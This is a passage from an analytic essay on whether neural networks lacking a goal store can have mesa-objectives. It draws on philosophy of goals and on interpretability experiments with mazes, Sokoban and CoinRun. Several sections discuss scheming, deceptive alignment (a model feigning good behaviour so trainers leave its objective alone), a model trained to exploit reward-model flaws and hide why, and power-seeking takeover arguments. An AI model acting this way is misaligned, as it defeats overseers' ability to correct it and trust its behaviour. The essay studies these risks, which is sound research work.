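Experiments can sometimes decide between two goals, however, which is difficult to explain if goals exist only in the observer's mind. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water each day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, even if the benefit lies elsewhere, since researchers can shine an artificial light on the water and see how the plankton respond. This test would show an observer who had attributed the wrong goal to the plankton that they were mistaken.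 Okasha thinks the benefit is probably escape from predators rather than oxygen, as Wright had it, but the same test applies.

### Do motives explain behaviour?

Psychologists have a similar argument about their own theories. They often explain a student's persistence with a hard puzzle by her need for competence. In a 2025 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Kou Murayama and Hayley Jach called this a black box. In their view, researchers treat such a motive as the cause of many kinds of behaviour without saying what it is or how it produces any of them. They want psychologists to study the mental computations behind the behaviour instead, such as how a person estimates what she will get from an activity. They argue that a motive is a regularity people perceive in their experience and behaviour, not a single thing that drives them.

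In their reply, Sheldon and Ryan argue that psychologists gain something by keeping the larger motives, and that Murayama and Jach's approach relies on such motives without naming them. A model in which the student gets a small internal reward whenever she improves at the puzzle explains a great deal, but it assumes that improving matters to her, which may be what they mean.

The charge of relabelling is fair if the only evidence for the student's need for competence is that she keeps at the puzzle, because the need then cannot explain why she does. If the need also predicts that she will pick a harder puzzle next and lose interest when she learns that she succeeded by luck, attributing it to her goes beyond the original observation. Murayama and Jach could grant this and still ask what mechanism produces her behaviour. Dennett similarly said that his own strategy works for people because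 evolution has made them fairly rational, and that this is true but tells us almost nothing about the machinery.

### What each account requires of a network

Step 2, that as far as anyone knows the brain has no separate store for long-term goals, is a claim for neuroscientists to check. Most of the accounts leave it open, but they differ over how much it matters. For an interpretationist or a dispositionalist, step 3 follows directly from what it is to have a goal, so searching the brain for a goal store adds nothing to the argument. For a representationalist, the brain does matter, because Ana must have an inner state that stands for her goal. A representationalist can accept step 3 only because that state doesn't need a store of its own.

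The drawback is that step 5 gives a representationalist less. On his account, a network without a goal store can have goals, but only if someone could in principle point to the state that represents them. That may be difficult even if the state exists. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post giving the personal view of a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, raises doubts about the hope that a network's contents divide neatly into one piece per concept.

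The table's projectivism row follows Okasha in applying the view to organisms in general, so it allows that people may really have their goals in mind. Someone who also applied projectivism to people would give the same answers as an eliminativist.

| Account | Step 1: people have goals | Step 2: the brain has no known store for long-term goals | Step 3: goals need no store | Step 4: what makes attributions true can be present in a network | Step 5: a network without a store can have goals | What one would have to find in a network |
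|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | Yes | Open | Yes, but they need a representation | Yes, if a network can have states with the right content | Yes, if it has such a state | A state that stands for the outcome and that changes what the network does, across many situations, when someone alters it |
| Interpretationism | Yes | Open, and makes no difference | Yes, by definition | Yes | Yes | A goal that predicts the network's behaviour in new situations better than equally short rivals do |
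| Dispositionalism | Yes, to varying degrees | Open, and makes no difference | Yes, by definition | In part, depending on whether feelings count | In part | A stable profile of actions and reasoning that fits the goal, and perhaps feelings too |
| Eliminativism | No | Yes, since there are no goals to store | No, since people are no longer an example | No | No | Nothing would count; one should describe the mechanism instead |
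| Projectivism | Yes, for people who have a goal in mind | Open | Open | No, or only by analogy | Only as a useful way of speaking | Nothing that would make the attribution true, though successful predictions would make it useful |

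## Mesa-objective talk without a goal store

If Ana can have a goal without a goal store, a network may be able to as well. But it does not follow that we may talk about the network's mesa-objective (step 6), as some writers conclude, because "mesa-objective" means more than "goal".

Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-objective to be represented in the system, so a system that represents no objective has no mesa-objective, however purposeful it looks. A network without a goal store might still have a mesa-objective, since the objective could be so mixed up with the network's knowledge that nobody could change it separately. Showing this would require examining the network. The human case isn't evidence for it, because nobody has shown that Ana compares her options against a represented objective when she buys gum instead of patches. At most, her case shows that a system without a known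 goal store can have a goal or a behavioural objective.

Many people use the word for humans anyway. Hanada credits people with objectives of their own, "such as pleasure, love and curiosity". Nothing suggests that the brain combines these three into one score, so Hanada seems to be using the word loosely, as one of the 2019 paper's co-authors admitted to doing. Step 6 could become true if everyone agreed on a looser sense, but the word would then convey less information than it does in the strict sense.

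### Looser senses and what they cost

We could say that a system has a mesa-objective whenever treating it as if it had one predicts its behaviour well. MacDermott and colleagues give a precise definition along these lines, in which a decision is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict it by assuming the system is optimizing for that outcome. A mouse that turns towards the cheese at every junction of a maze scores high, and one that turns at random scores low.

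Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that if there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so the measure cannot separate a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. The same thing happens if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Even in an ordinary maze, it is unclear which goal we are measuring, because the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

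That conclusion seems too strong. Ana's goal is vague in the same way, since it leaves open whether a cigar counts as smoking, and how well a model fits can be an objective matter, as Dennett argued about his rows of dots. But the result does depend on which goals the investigator thought of and which mazes she tried. The bigger problem is that an agent that finds keys by following walls would also have a mesa-objective, at least in mazes where that method works. A researcher who learned that a network had a mesa-objective would then no longer have any reason to expect a search inside it.

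Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, treats agency as a matter of degree. To detect mesa-optimizers, Kapelko proposes measuring how far a system's behaviour is from an ideal agent's, using a method of comparing reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on behaviour. Such a scale would avoid arguments about borderline cases, but it has the same weakness. Where following walls works perfectly, the wall-follower and a network that plans its route would get the same score, although only the planner is a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense.

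We could also count objectives that come with a task as mesa-objectives. If a user asks an assistant built on a language model to make sure she gets to a meeting next Thursday, or to investigate a scientific question, the assistant pursues something definite and works around obstacles. The sceptical essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* uses these examples to show that a system's aims may come from its prompts rather than from its trained parameters. But Hubinger and colleagues were worried about a lasting objective that training leaves behind and that may differ from the base objective. Calling a prompted aim a mesa-objective would change the word's meaning, since each user would supply a new one.

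Finally, we could apply the word "mesa-objective" to a collection of influences, each of which affects decisions only in certain situations. Shard theory describes people as having such a collection.

### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory from ideas in neuroscience and reinforcement learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. Seeing the smile activates her brain's reward centre, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. These thoughts then influence her more in similar situations. Turner and Pope call such an influence a shard, and they think human values consist of shards.

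Proponents of shard theory take people as evidence about trained agents. *Shard Theory*, a LessWrong forum entry, defines shards as computations that steer behaviour in neural networks "biological and artificial". If reinforcement produced a collection of context-dependent influences on behaviour in people, it may do the same in machines.

The theory says that one shard leads Ana to buy patches when she passes a pharmacy, and another leads her to smoke when her friends do. If we call the whole collection of shards her mesa-objective, that objective need not rank all her options consistently, so we can no longer infer that she will maximize any one thing. That inference is much of what makes mesa-optimizers worrying.

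*Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares shard theory with research on learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning well, but it leaves out top-down influences, which may make human values less local than the theory implies. The study of goal commitment supports this objection, because a goal changed how people judged things that had played no part in forming it. Ana's decision to quit may likewise affect which parties she goes to.

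A more recent forum thread, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, asks how the theory has held up now that language models write out their reasoning before they answer. One commenter replies that the theory describes current language models and the usual behaviour of people fairly well, though it fits animals better than adult humans. The commenter accepts the theory's main lesson, that these models do not maximize anything or aim at reward, but expects more intelligent systems to reflect on their aims, become more coherent, and perhaps end up maximizing something.

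Shard theorists may agree. The thread lists nine theses attributed to the theory, including that "agentic shards", roughly those that plan, will seize power. A network could then start as a tangle and end up close to the 2019 picture. If so, the human precedent describes a stage of development, and it is hard to say how long that stage lasts.

### Messy goals and danger

Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness has much in common with shard theory. For example, you may not want a cookie until you walk past the jar. People also follow rules such as "honesty is the best policy" without working out each time whether honesty serves their ends. Carlsmith calls behaviour "sphex-ish" if it looks purposeful but depends on rules that fail when circumstances change a little. The name comes from a digger wasp known for repeating a routine when someone disturbs it.

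Carlsmith expects AI systems at roughly human level to fall, like people, somewhere between the wasp and a perfectly flexible planner. Planning is useful in varied environments, but rules of thumb are faster and often work better in a narrow one. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, even though those instincts would mislead her in cryptocurrency.

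A network without a mesa-objective can still be dangerous. Carlsmith observes that messiness is compatible with seeking power and similar dangers, and gives humans as his evidence. Some people have conquered countries, whether or not their brains have a goal store. This is the most important thing the human precedent contributes to the discussion of safety.

Carlsmith suspects that scheming, or behaving well in training in order to gain power later, requires somewhat cleaner goals than ordinary helpfulness does. A helpful assistant can get much of its reward through learned habits and tastes, whereas a schemer has to be helpful because it calculates that this will bring it power, and has to be ready to stop when it won't. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, adapts its play in order to win, but it would have to be much more goal-directed to play well only as a step towards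 power.

In his full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith estimates a 25% chance that training would produce schemers if it produces goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. He also says that confusion about goal-directedness is one of the most likely ways in which discussions of AI risk could be substantially misguided. The human precedent is more relevant to whether training would produce such goal-directed systems than to the 25% estimate.

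Carlsmith returns to the tangle in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, where he argues that an AI is not alien just because its behaviour comes from a complex tangle, since human behaviour does too. He would ask whether the system's overall behaviour differs from a human's in catastrophic ways, which makes the question of a goal store much less important. However, he also thinks that strange motives would make it harder to predict what a system will do in new situations.

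### Goal realism and the hospital planner

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) starts from an argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that fakes good behaviour. According to this argument, very many goals would give an AI a reason to fake good behaviour, but few would make it behave well for its own sake.

They reply that the same reasoning would show that networks cannot learn addition. With numbers from 0 to 9,999, there are 10,000² = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A network trained on 992 of these problems could answer all of them correctly and still do anything on the rest, in

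$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

different ways. Almost all of these are wrong nearly everywhere, yet trained networks do learn to add. Defenders of the counting argument answered that we should give simpler possibilities more weight, which would explain why networks learn to add while leaving many simple but bad goals in the running. Kapelko has the opposite problem to explain. By that account, functions that behave like agents make up a vanishingly small share of all functions, but training is still likely to find them. Counting alone does not tell us what training will produce.

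Someone could defend counting goals but not behaviours by saying that goals come first and explain behaviour. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism and associate it with the idea of a goal slot. On their view, goal reductionism, a network learns many context-dependent rules of thumb, and people may sum up its behaviour by attributing a goal to it. They add that a separate slot would be inefficient, because a system that could serve any goal would have to keep information that its present task doesn't need. A critic replied that evolution shaped organisms as wholes and still produced separate organs, so training a network as a whole doesn't rule out separate parts.

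They also argue that even if a system did represent an objective, that objective might not be its goal. Their example is a program that plans operations for a hospital. A language model proposes N plans, and a second network, trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The program chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. It searches among options for one that scores well on an explicit objective, so it is an optimizer by the 2019 definition.

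What the program does, however, depends on both parts. Suppose that once in 10,000 proposals the language model suggests that staff keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, and that the second network gives this plan the lowest risk of all. The chance that the plan appears at least once is

$$1 - 0.9999^{N}$$

With ten proposals, this chance is about 0.1%, and the program will nearly always choose an ordinary operation that looks fairly safe. With 100,000 proposals, it is over 99.99%, and the program will nearly always choose the very clean room instead. The score works more like evidence that shifts the choice among the plans the language model tends to propose than like an aim. Belrose and Pope doubt that even a huge number of proposals would lead the program to blackmail the hospital's managers, because a network trained on old medical cases would not rate such a plan as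 especially safe.

One could object that we have merely misdescribed the program's goal. With a large N, it is very good at finding plans with low scores, and if a programmer replaced the second network, it would find different plans. But it doesn't try to lower its scores by any other means, such as altering the server it runs on. Belrose and Pope concede that real inner optimizers would not simply sample plans at random, but think they wouldn't pursue their objectives by other means either. A system that could work out the consequences of its plans and revise them might do so.

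The planner has a represented objective but pursues nothing in the wider world, while Ana pursues something in many different ways, although nobody has found a represented objective in her. These two cases make it doubtful that search guided by a represented objective is either necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. Hubinger and colleagues had left that question open in a footnote.

Belrose and Pope cite Dennett, the Churchlands and Alex Rosenberg as evidence that some form of goal reductionism is popular among philosophers. Dennett only partly agrees with Belrose and Pope. He thinks the patterns behind goal talk are real, so he would probably reject the suggestion that a system has no true goal until somebody chooses to describe it as having one.

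In a footnote, Belrose and Pope argue that behaviour is more basic than goals because a goal cannot change without a change in behaviour in at least one possible situation. They admit that this argument is not airtight and that someone could reduce goals to brain states instead. The word "possible" matters because two networks could behave identically in every test and differ only when they had a chance to seize power. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but that estimate depends mostly on their claims about what training produces. Goal reductionism alone would not support it.

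One reply on LessWrong said that their overall point about goals was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans, though it called most of their arguments confused. The commenter thought that people solve large new problems by splitting them into smaller ones, which requires a kind of explicit search, and doubted that the networks of the time did this internally. If so, people are a poor precedent for those networks, which lack this inner structure. Brain research shows that people plan, but not that they always plan for one objective, so it doesn't settle the matter.

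### Behaviour in familiar and new settings

People who say that a network has a mesa-objective usually want to draw conclusions from this, such as how it will behave in situations like those it was trained on. The human case suggests that such predictions don't require a goal store, since Ana's friends can predict that she will refuse a cigarette at lunch without knowing anything about her brain. But the predictions don't require saying that the network has a goal either. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who says only that a model is a tangle that reliably gets high reward in training, and this sceptic would predict its behaviour in those situations just as well.

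Goals become useful in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective there because it computes its actions from that objective. They call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective in training but not elsewhere, as with the maze agent that seeks red things instead of doors.

People and animals also carry their goals into new situations. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives the example of a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and push it when a note sounds. An experimenter then puts the rat six steps away. If it has learned only a series of movements, it will walk three steps and paw the air. If we expect it to walk six, we are treating it as having a goal. The essay argues that an interesting notion of a goal needs both a stable end and the ability to get around obstacles. A cactus grows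 spines that protect it from animals, but it grows them even in a greenhouse. An ant infected with a certain parasite spends part of its time looking for food, but every night it climbs a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it.

Neither requirement involves a goal store, so the human case shows that a system without a known store can pursue a goal in new situations, but not that a particular network will. It also gives little help in working out which goal the network has. Belrose and Pope discuss Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where the frog lives, small black dots are usually flies, so natural selection could not favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Belrose and Pope think that there is no precise fact about which the frog aims at, and that selection only had to make it behave well in the situations it was likely to meet. That is reasonable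 while the frog stays in its pond, but anyone who moves it to a place full of black dots that aren't flies will want to know what it does there.

We have a lifetime's experience of making such inferences about people. For networks, researchers have to test each goal in changed conditions and check that the network is able to succeed there, since it may fail for lack of skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports mixed results. An agent coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, but it was influenced by irrelevant cues that resembled goals.

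### Means, ends and useful subgoals

The human case most strongly supports the inference from goals to means. As far as anyone knows, Ana can switch from patches to gum without a goal store.

Researchers on AI safety often infer something stronger, that a system with almost any goal will seek power and resources, because these help with almost everything. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* distinguishes between a subgoal being useful and the system pursuing it. In its example, someone could use the money in a badly guarded bank but would not rob it unless that was the best thing to do, all things considered. Ana could use the money too, for a good clinic, but she has many other concerns that count against robbery. In a messy system, such concerns may be enough to stop a subgoal from getting out of hand.

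The AI takeover stories that the essay examines also assume that training will give a system preferences that stay the same in every context and concern what happens after its present task. The author calls this consequentialist planning and sees no good argument that it is the default. People who train as lawyers show that it is possible to pursue distant ends for years without a known goal store, but not that gradient descent will usually produce such ends. The planner has an explicit objective but no useful subgoals, so the explicit objective isn't what makes the difference. It matters more whether a system can foresee the consequences of its actions and how far ahead its concerns extend.

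### Resistance to having the goal changed

A system with a fixed objective has a reason to protect that objective, because a later version with a different objective would do less to achieve the current one. Hanada describes a model that understands it is in training and behaves as its makers want so that they do not modify its objective. This is deceptive alignment, another name for much of what Carlsmith calls scheming.

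People sometimes resist changes to their goals. Carlsmith points out that humans generally resist death and brainwashing, though they are not currently trying to kill everyone. People can also pretend to have goals they don't have. Spies work for governments they despise, and some people take jobs at hedge funds only so they can give the money away. So a system can protect or hide its aims even if no one has found a goal store in it.

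But people don't protect all their aims. Ana wears nicotine patches to stop craving cigarettes. She would be delighted if someone removed the craving overnight, but she would object if someone removed her wish to quit. Predicting that she will resist changes to "her goal" is therefore of little use until we know which of her wants is meant. The method of change matters too. Most people would let a friend talk them out of a bad plan, but would refuse surgery to remove it. The human case suggests that resistance depends on which goal is being changed and how.

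A goal can also be hard to change even if the network isn't trying to keep it. If a network's aims are spread over its habits, tastes and patterns of attention, training may have to change much of the network to give it a new goal. Carlsmith uses this point to question how easily training could turn an honest model into a schemer.

Mixed values may also make pretending harder. Bob, the animal lover in Carlsmith's factory-farm example, would probably work less well than Fred however hard he tried. A network like Bob would do worse in training than one that simply liked the task, and gradient descent would tend to correct it. But the spies show that this is not always so, and Carlsmith concludes only that we can't assume schemers would perform equally well.

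### A goal that someone can find and edit

The human case gives almost no support to the hope of making a network safe by finding its mesa-objective and replacing it. Nobody has found Ana's long-term goal in her brain, let alone changed it directly. If researchers define "mesa-objective" loosely enough to apply to people, they can no longer assume that they can locate and edit one.

A network might still be easier to edit than a person. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) report that they could read the next step of a programming task from a small set of a language model's components before the model wrote any of the code for that step, and could transfer the step to another programming language. They propose that the model repeatedly works out the goal from the instructions in its prompt instead of carrying it along. For these tasks, the prompt may be the nearest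 thing to a goal store, and anyone can read and edit it. An objective that training had left in the model's parameters would not be written in the prompt.

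## Evidence from trained networks

Researchers can record every unit in a trained network, change a few of them and run the same input again. Nobody can do this with Ana's brain and the party, so the four tests for a goal store (reading the goal, replacing it, finding one state at work in many situations, and removing it) are much easier to try on a network. Several groups have done something close to one or two of these tests, but none of the studies below includes all four on the same network.

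### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers gave small mazes to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI has released for anyone to run. Each maze was written as text, with one letter for the agent, another for the goal and a symbol for each piece of wall. The model saw the whole maze and chose one step at a time, and the researchers compared each step with the best one available. The model's steps were optimal 97% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 79% of the time on grids 15 squares wide.

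A lower score could mean that the model is worse at large mazes or that it isn't heading for the goal. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so at least the model was not relying on a quirk such as a preference for going right.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small program that predicts facts from a network's internal activity, to identify what each square of the maze contained. It used the activity just before the model began its written reasoning. On grids 11 squares wide, it got 76% of the squares right. It found the goal square between 83% and 99% of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but it also tended to mark neighbouring squares as the goal. A simpler probe, which could only take a weighted sum of the activity, got 39% of the squares right. The model seems to have an imprecise map of the maze in a form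 that is hard to read.

The blur may explain some bad steps. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right in the decoded one, as if the model were heading sensibly for a slightly misplaced goal. Overall, though, the real maze predicted the model's steps better than the decoded one (87% against 83%). The researchers think this is because they had reduced each blurred location to a single square. When they allowed several likely squares, the decoded maze predicted steps better than the real one, but allowing more squares also makes it easier for any step to count as right.

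Another probe predicted the model's next ten steps all at once. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe got the next step right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got only 42%, but it was better at longer sequences. It predicted the first five steps correctly in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% (0.25⁵) for guessing.

The researchers also tried to change where the model was going. They ran it on two mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, copied activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the model's step changed. Copying one layer of the network at a time never changed the step in 456 attempts, but copying every layer at once always did. As a check, they used pairs of mazes that called for the same step, and the copying changed nothing in 144 attempts.

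This model roughly passes the reading test but fails the replacement test at every layer the researchers tried individually. A probe shows only that information is present, and the network may not use it where the probe finds it. Copying the activations at every layer for a square of the maze does work, but this is nearly the same as editing that square in the prompt, so it doesn't show that the model has a separate goal. A coordinated change across layers might still move the goal without changing the walls, but nobody has found one for this model. The researchers did not try to remove the goal.

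### A planted objective

The agent in the maze got its goal from the prompt, whereas a mesa-objective would come from training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have such an objective, to see whether investigators could find it. They first trained the model on documents that described invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal why. It also exploited other flaws that it had seen only in the documents.

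Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded. Those three searched the training data, studied the model's behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features that a person can try to label. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

The model's use of flaws it had not rehearsed is good evidence on the reuse test. Adding chocolate to a recipe has little in common with the other flaws except that reward models supposedly score them all highly, much as Ana's patches and her new social life share only an aim. A collection of separate habits would not have extended to new cases like this. The result on the reading test is less clear, because the successful teams could search training data that stated the objective, and no such documents would exist for an objective that arose by accident. The teams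 looked for the objective but did not try to replace it.

Research on character traits comes closer to replacement. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had language models answer questions while showing a trait, such as flattering the user, and again while avoiding it. They averaged the activity in each case and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, a list of numbers that someone can add to the model's activity while it runs. Adding the flattery direction made the model flatter more, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The researchers could also tell from the activity, before the model answered, how flattering the answer was likely to be.

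One direction works for many questions, so these traits pass the reading and reuse tests fairly well. In the replacement and removal tests, strong changes also made the models worse at tests of general knowledge. However, a trait is not quite a goal. Someone who flatters everybody may want to be liked or may just have the habit, and turning the flattery up or down doesn't show which.

### Drifting goals and scattered errors

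*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gave language model agents a goal in the prompt, then pressured them to pursue something else. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting. Every model drifted to some extent, and drift increased as models became more prone to repeating patterns in the accumulated text. Ana's goal weakens at parties and recovers when she goes home. Similarly, if a model repeatedly works out its goal from everything in front of it, we should expect the goal to weaken as other text accumulates. The models tested are old, and newer ones may drift less.

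Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently or erratically. They used a standard way of dividing up errors:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that answers 12 every time has an average squared error of 4, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance, so its incoherence is 1.

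A system that competently pursued a wrong objective should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues found that models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned and acted. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, though this depended on the task. These results make it less likely that a hidden mesa-objective causes most of the models' mistakes. The models could still have goals, since a person with a firm goal can also pursue it erratically, and Ana's lapses would look like variance too.

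### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked squares. She can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible, and she has to look ahead. Some networks learn to play well from model-free training, which never gives them a model of the game. The game is small enough for researchers to check whether such a network learns to search, as Hubinger and colleagues expected of good chess players.

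Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that such a network might record, for each square, the side from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Probes could read both from the network's activity much better than from the board. The readings mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes matched its later moves better, as expected if the network uses the time to plan.

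The researchers then changed the network's plans. They designed two sets of 200 levels that offered a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short one. They added the activity for "never" to squares on the short route and the activity for the right direction at the start of the long one. When they did this for the player's path, the network solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. For a box's path, it did so in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time on average.

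In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another network with the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. The network has 96 channels, which are grids of numbers laid out like the board, and 59 of them hold pieces of planned routes. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces a negative value, which spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

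When the researchers wiped what these 59 channels carried over from one moment to the next, the share of levels that the network solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Their smaller number doesn't fully explain the difference, because wiping a random 37 of the 59 route channels still reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers understood the mechanism well enough to extend the network's abilities. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they made the connections that lengthen routes 1.4 times as strong.

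This is strong evidence for the part of the 2019 definition that requires a mesa-optimizer to search among options. However, all of these tests succeed for plans, which are different from goals. After Bush and colleagues edited a route, the network still pushed every box onto a target. It just took a longer route, as Ana might buy gum because the pharmacy had run out of patches. The aim of getting boxes onto targets may be built into the connections that start routes at the targets. If so, an investigator would have to rewrite part of the search to give the network another aim. Nobody has tried to make this network do something else with the boxes.

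### Coins and cheese

Earlier experiments on small agents mostly looked at their behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the dangers on the way. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The agent that heads for red things instead of doors would be making the same mistake.

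The agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. Training had produced that goal, and the experiment revealed it. Nobody had replaced the agent's goal, so the result does not show that the skill and the goal were separate. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

Agents went for the coin much more reliably when it was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirms the original result and adds that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to go back for the coin by continuing to practise on the new levels without any reward information. The learning process changed the goal in all three cases, whereas in the replacement test an investigator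 changes a finished system directly.

Langosco and colleagues also checked a natural candidate for the goal store, the critic, which is the part of an actor-critic learner that estimates future reward. It gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made that wall passable. If the actor were pursuing what the critic valued, it should have stopped at the wall, but it ran straight through in all 114 trials where it got that far. The actor had learned to go right, so an investigator who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's values would have been wrong.

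Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, later examined the internals of an agent from the same project. The agent is a network with 3.5 million parameters, trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Using three distances in the maze, the researchers correctly predicted which it would do in 82% of cases, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was nearer in a straight line, even when they allowed for the number of steps it would take. They concluded that the network pursues several goals that depend on context, as the shard theory of Alex Turner, who supervised their study, would predict.

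About halfway through the network, 11 of its 128 channels tracked the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the point of decision in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They then changed just one of the 32,768 activation values at that layer, so that one channel indicated cheese at a spot they chose, and the mouse often went there. This worked better for some spots than others, and moving the real cheese worked better than changing the activation, so the network must track cheese in other ways too.

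This resembles the fruit fly experiment, except that the mouse's channels follow the cheese, while the fly's bump of activity stayed put when the visual cue moved. Because the channels register something about the maze, changing them is closer to deceiving the mouse about where the cheese is than to giving it a new goal.

The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese, often to the same degree as if the network had not seen any, but adding it did not make the mouse more likely to go for it. Adding a vector for the top right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it made no difference. These edits could weaken one aim or strengthen another while the mouse continued to find its way, so they come closer to passing the replacement and removal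 tests. A true goal setting, however, should work in both directions, like the dial on a thermostat, and neither vector did. Mini and colleagues call the network's goal representations "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", though they could only partly retarget the mouse.

### Making an outcome worthless to a network

Two experiments on networks come near to outcome devaluation. In the GPT-OSS-20B study, some mazes had a locked door in front of the goal and a key to open it, and the model fetched the key every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model now picked up the key in only 17% of runs, and it reached the goal in 98.9% of them instead of 100%. If we treat fetching the key as the action under test and reaching the goal as the comparison, the difference of differences is

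$$D = (100 - 17) - (100 - 98.9) \approx 82$$

percentage points. The model's interest in the key therefore depended mostly on what the key was for. It did not depend on this entirely, since 75% of the model's mistaken steps in the maze without a door took it towards the key. When the researchers gave it two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. They suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

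The other experiment used an agent that learned entirely from reward. Langosco and colleagues built a version of Barnett's toy world with keys and chests, in which the agent earned a reward for opening chests but not for collecting keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This resembles a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, and as with the rat, there is more than one possible explanation. The agent may have learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

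Neither experiment made an outcome less valuable separately from the action that produces it, which is the essential step in the rat experiments. No published study appears to have done this with a network, but it would be feasible. An experimenter could train a small agent in a room with two levers, one yielding red coins and the other blue, with both colors bringing reward. She would continue its training in a room without levers, where red coins reduced its reward, until it avoided them. She would then return it to the first room, withhold all coins, stop the training and count the presses on each lever.

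An agent that has only learned which movement to make when it sees a lever would probably keep pressing for red coins, because it learned nothing about levers in the second room. An agent that represents the consequences of its actions, as the Sokoban network does, might stop. The test could therefore help distinguish Barnett's wall-follower from an agent that compares its options. The experimenter could also vary the amount of training in the first room to see whether networks, like rats, can become less flexible with practice.

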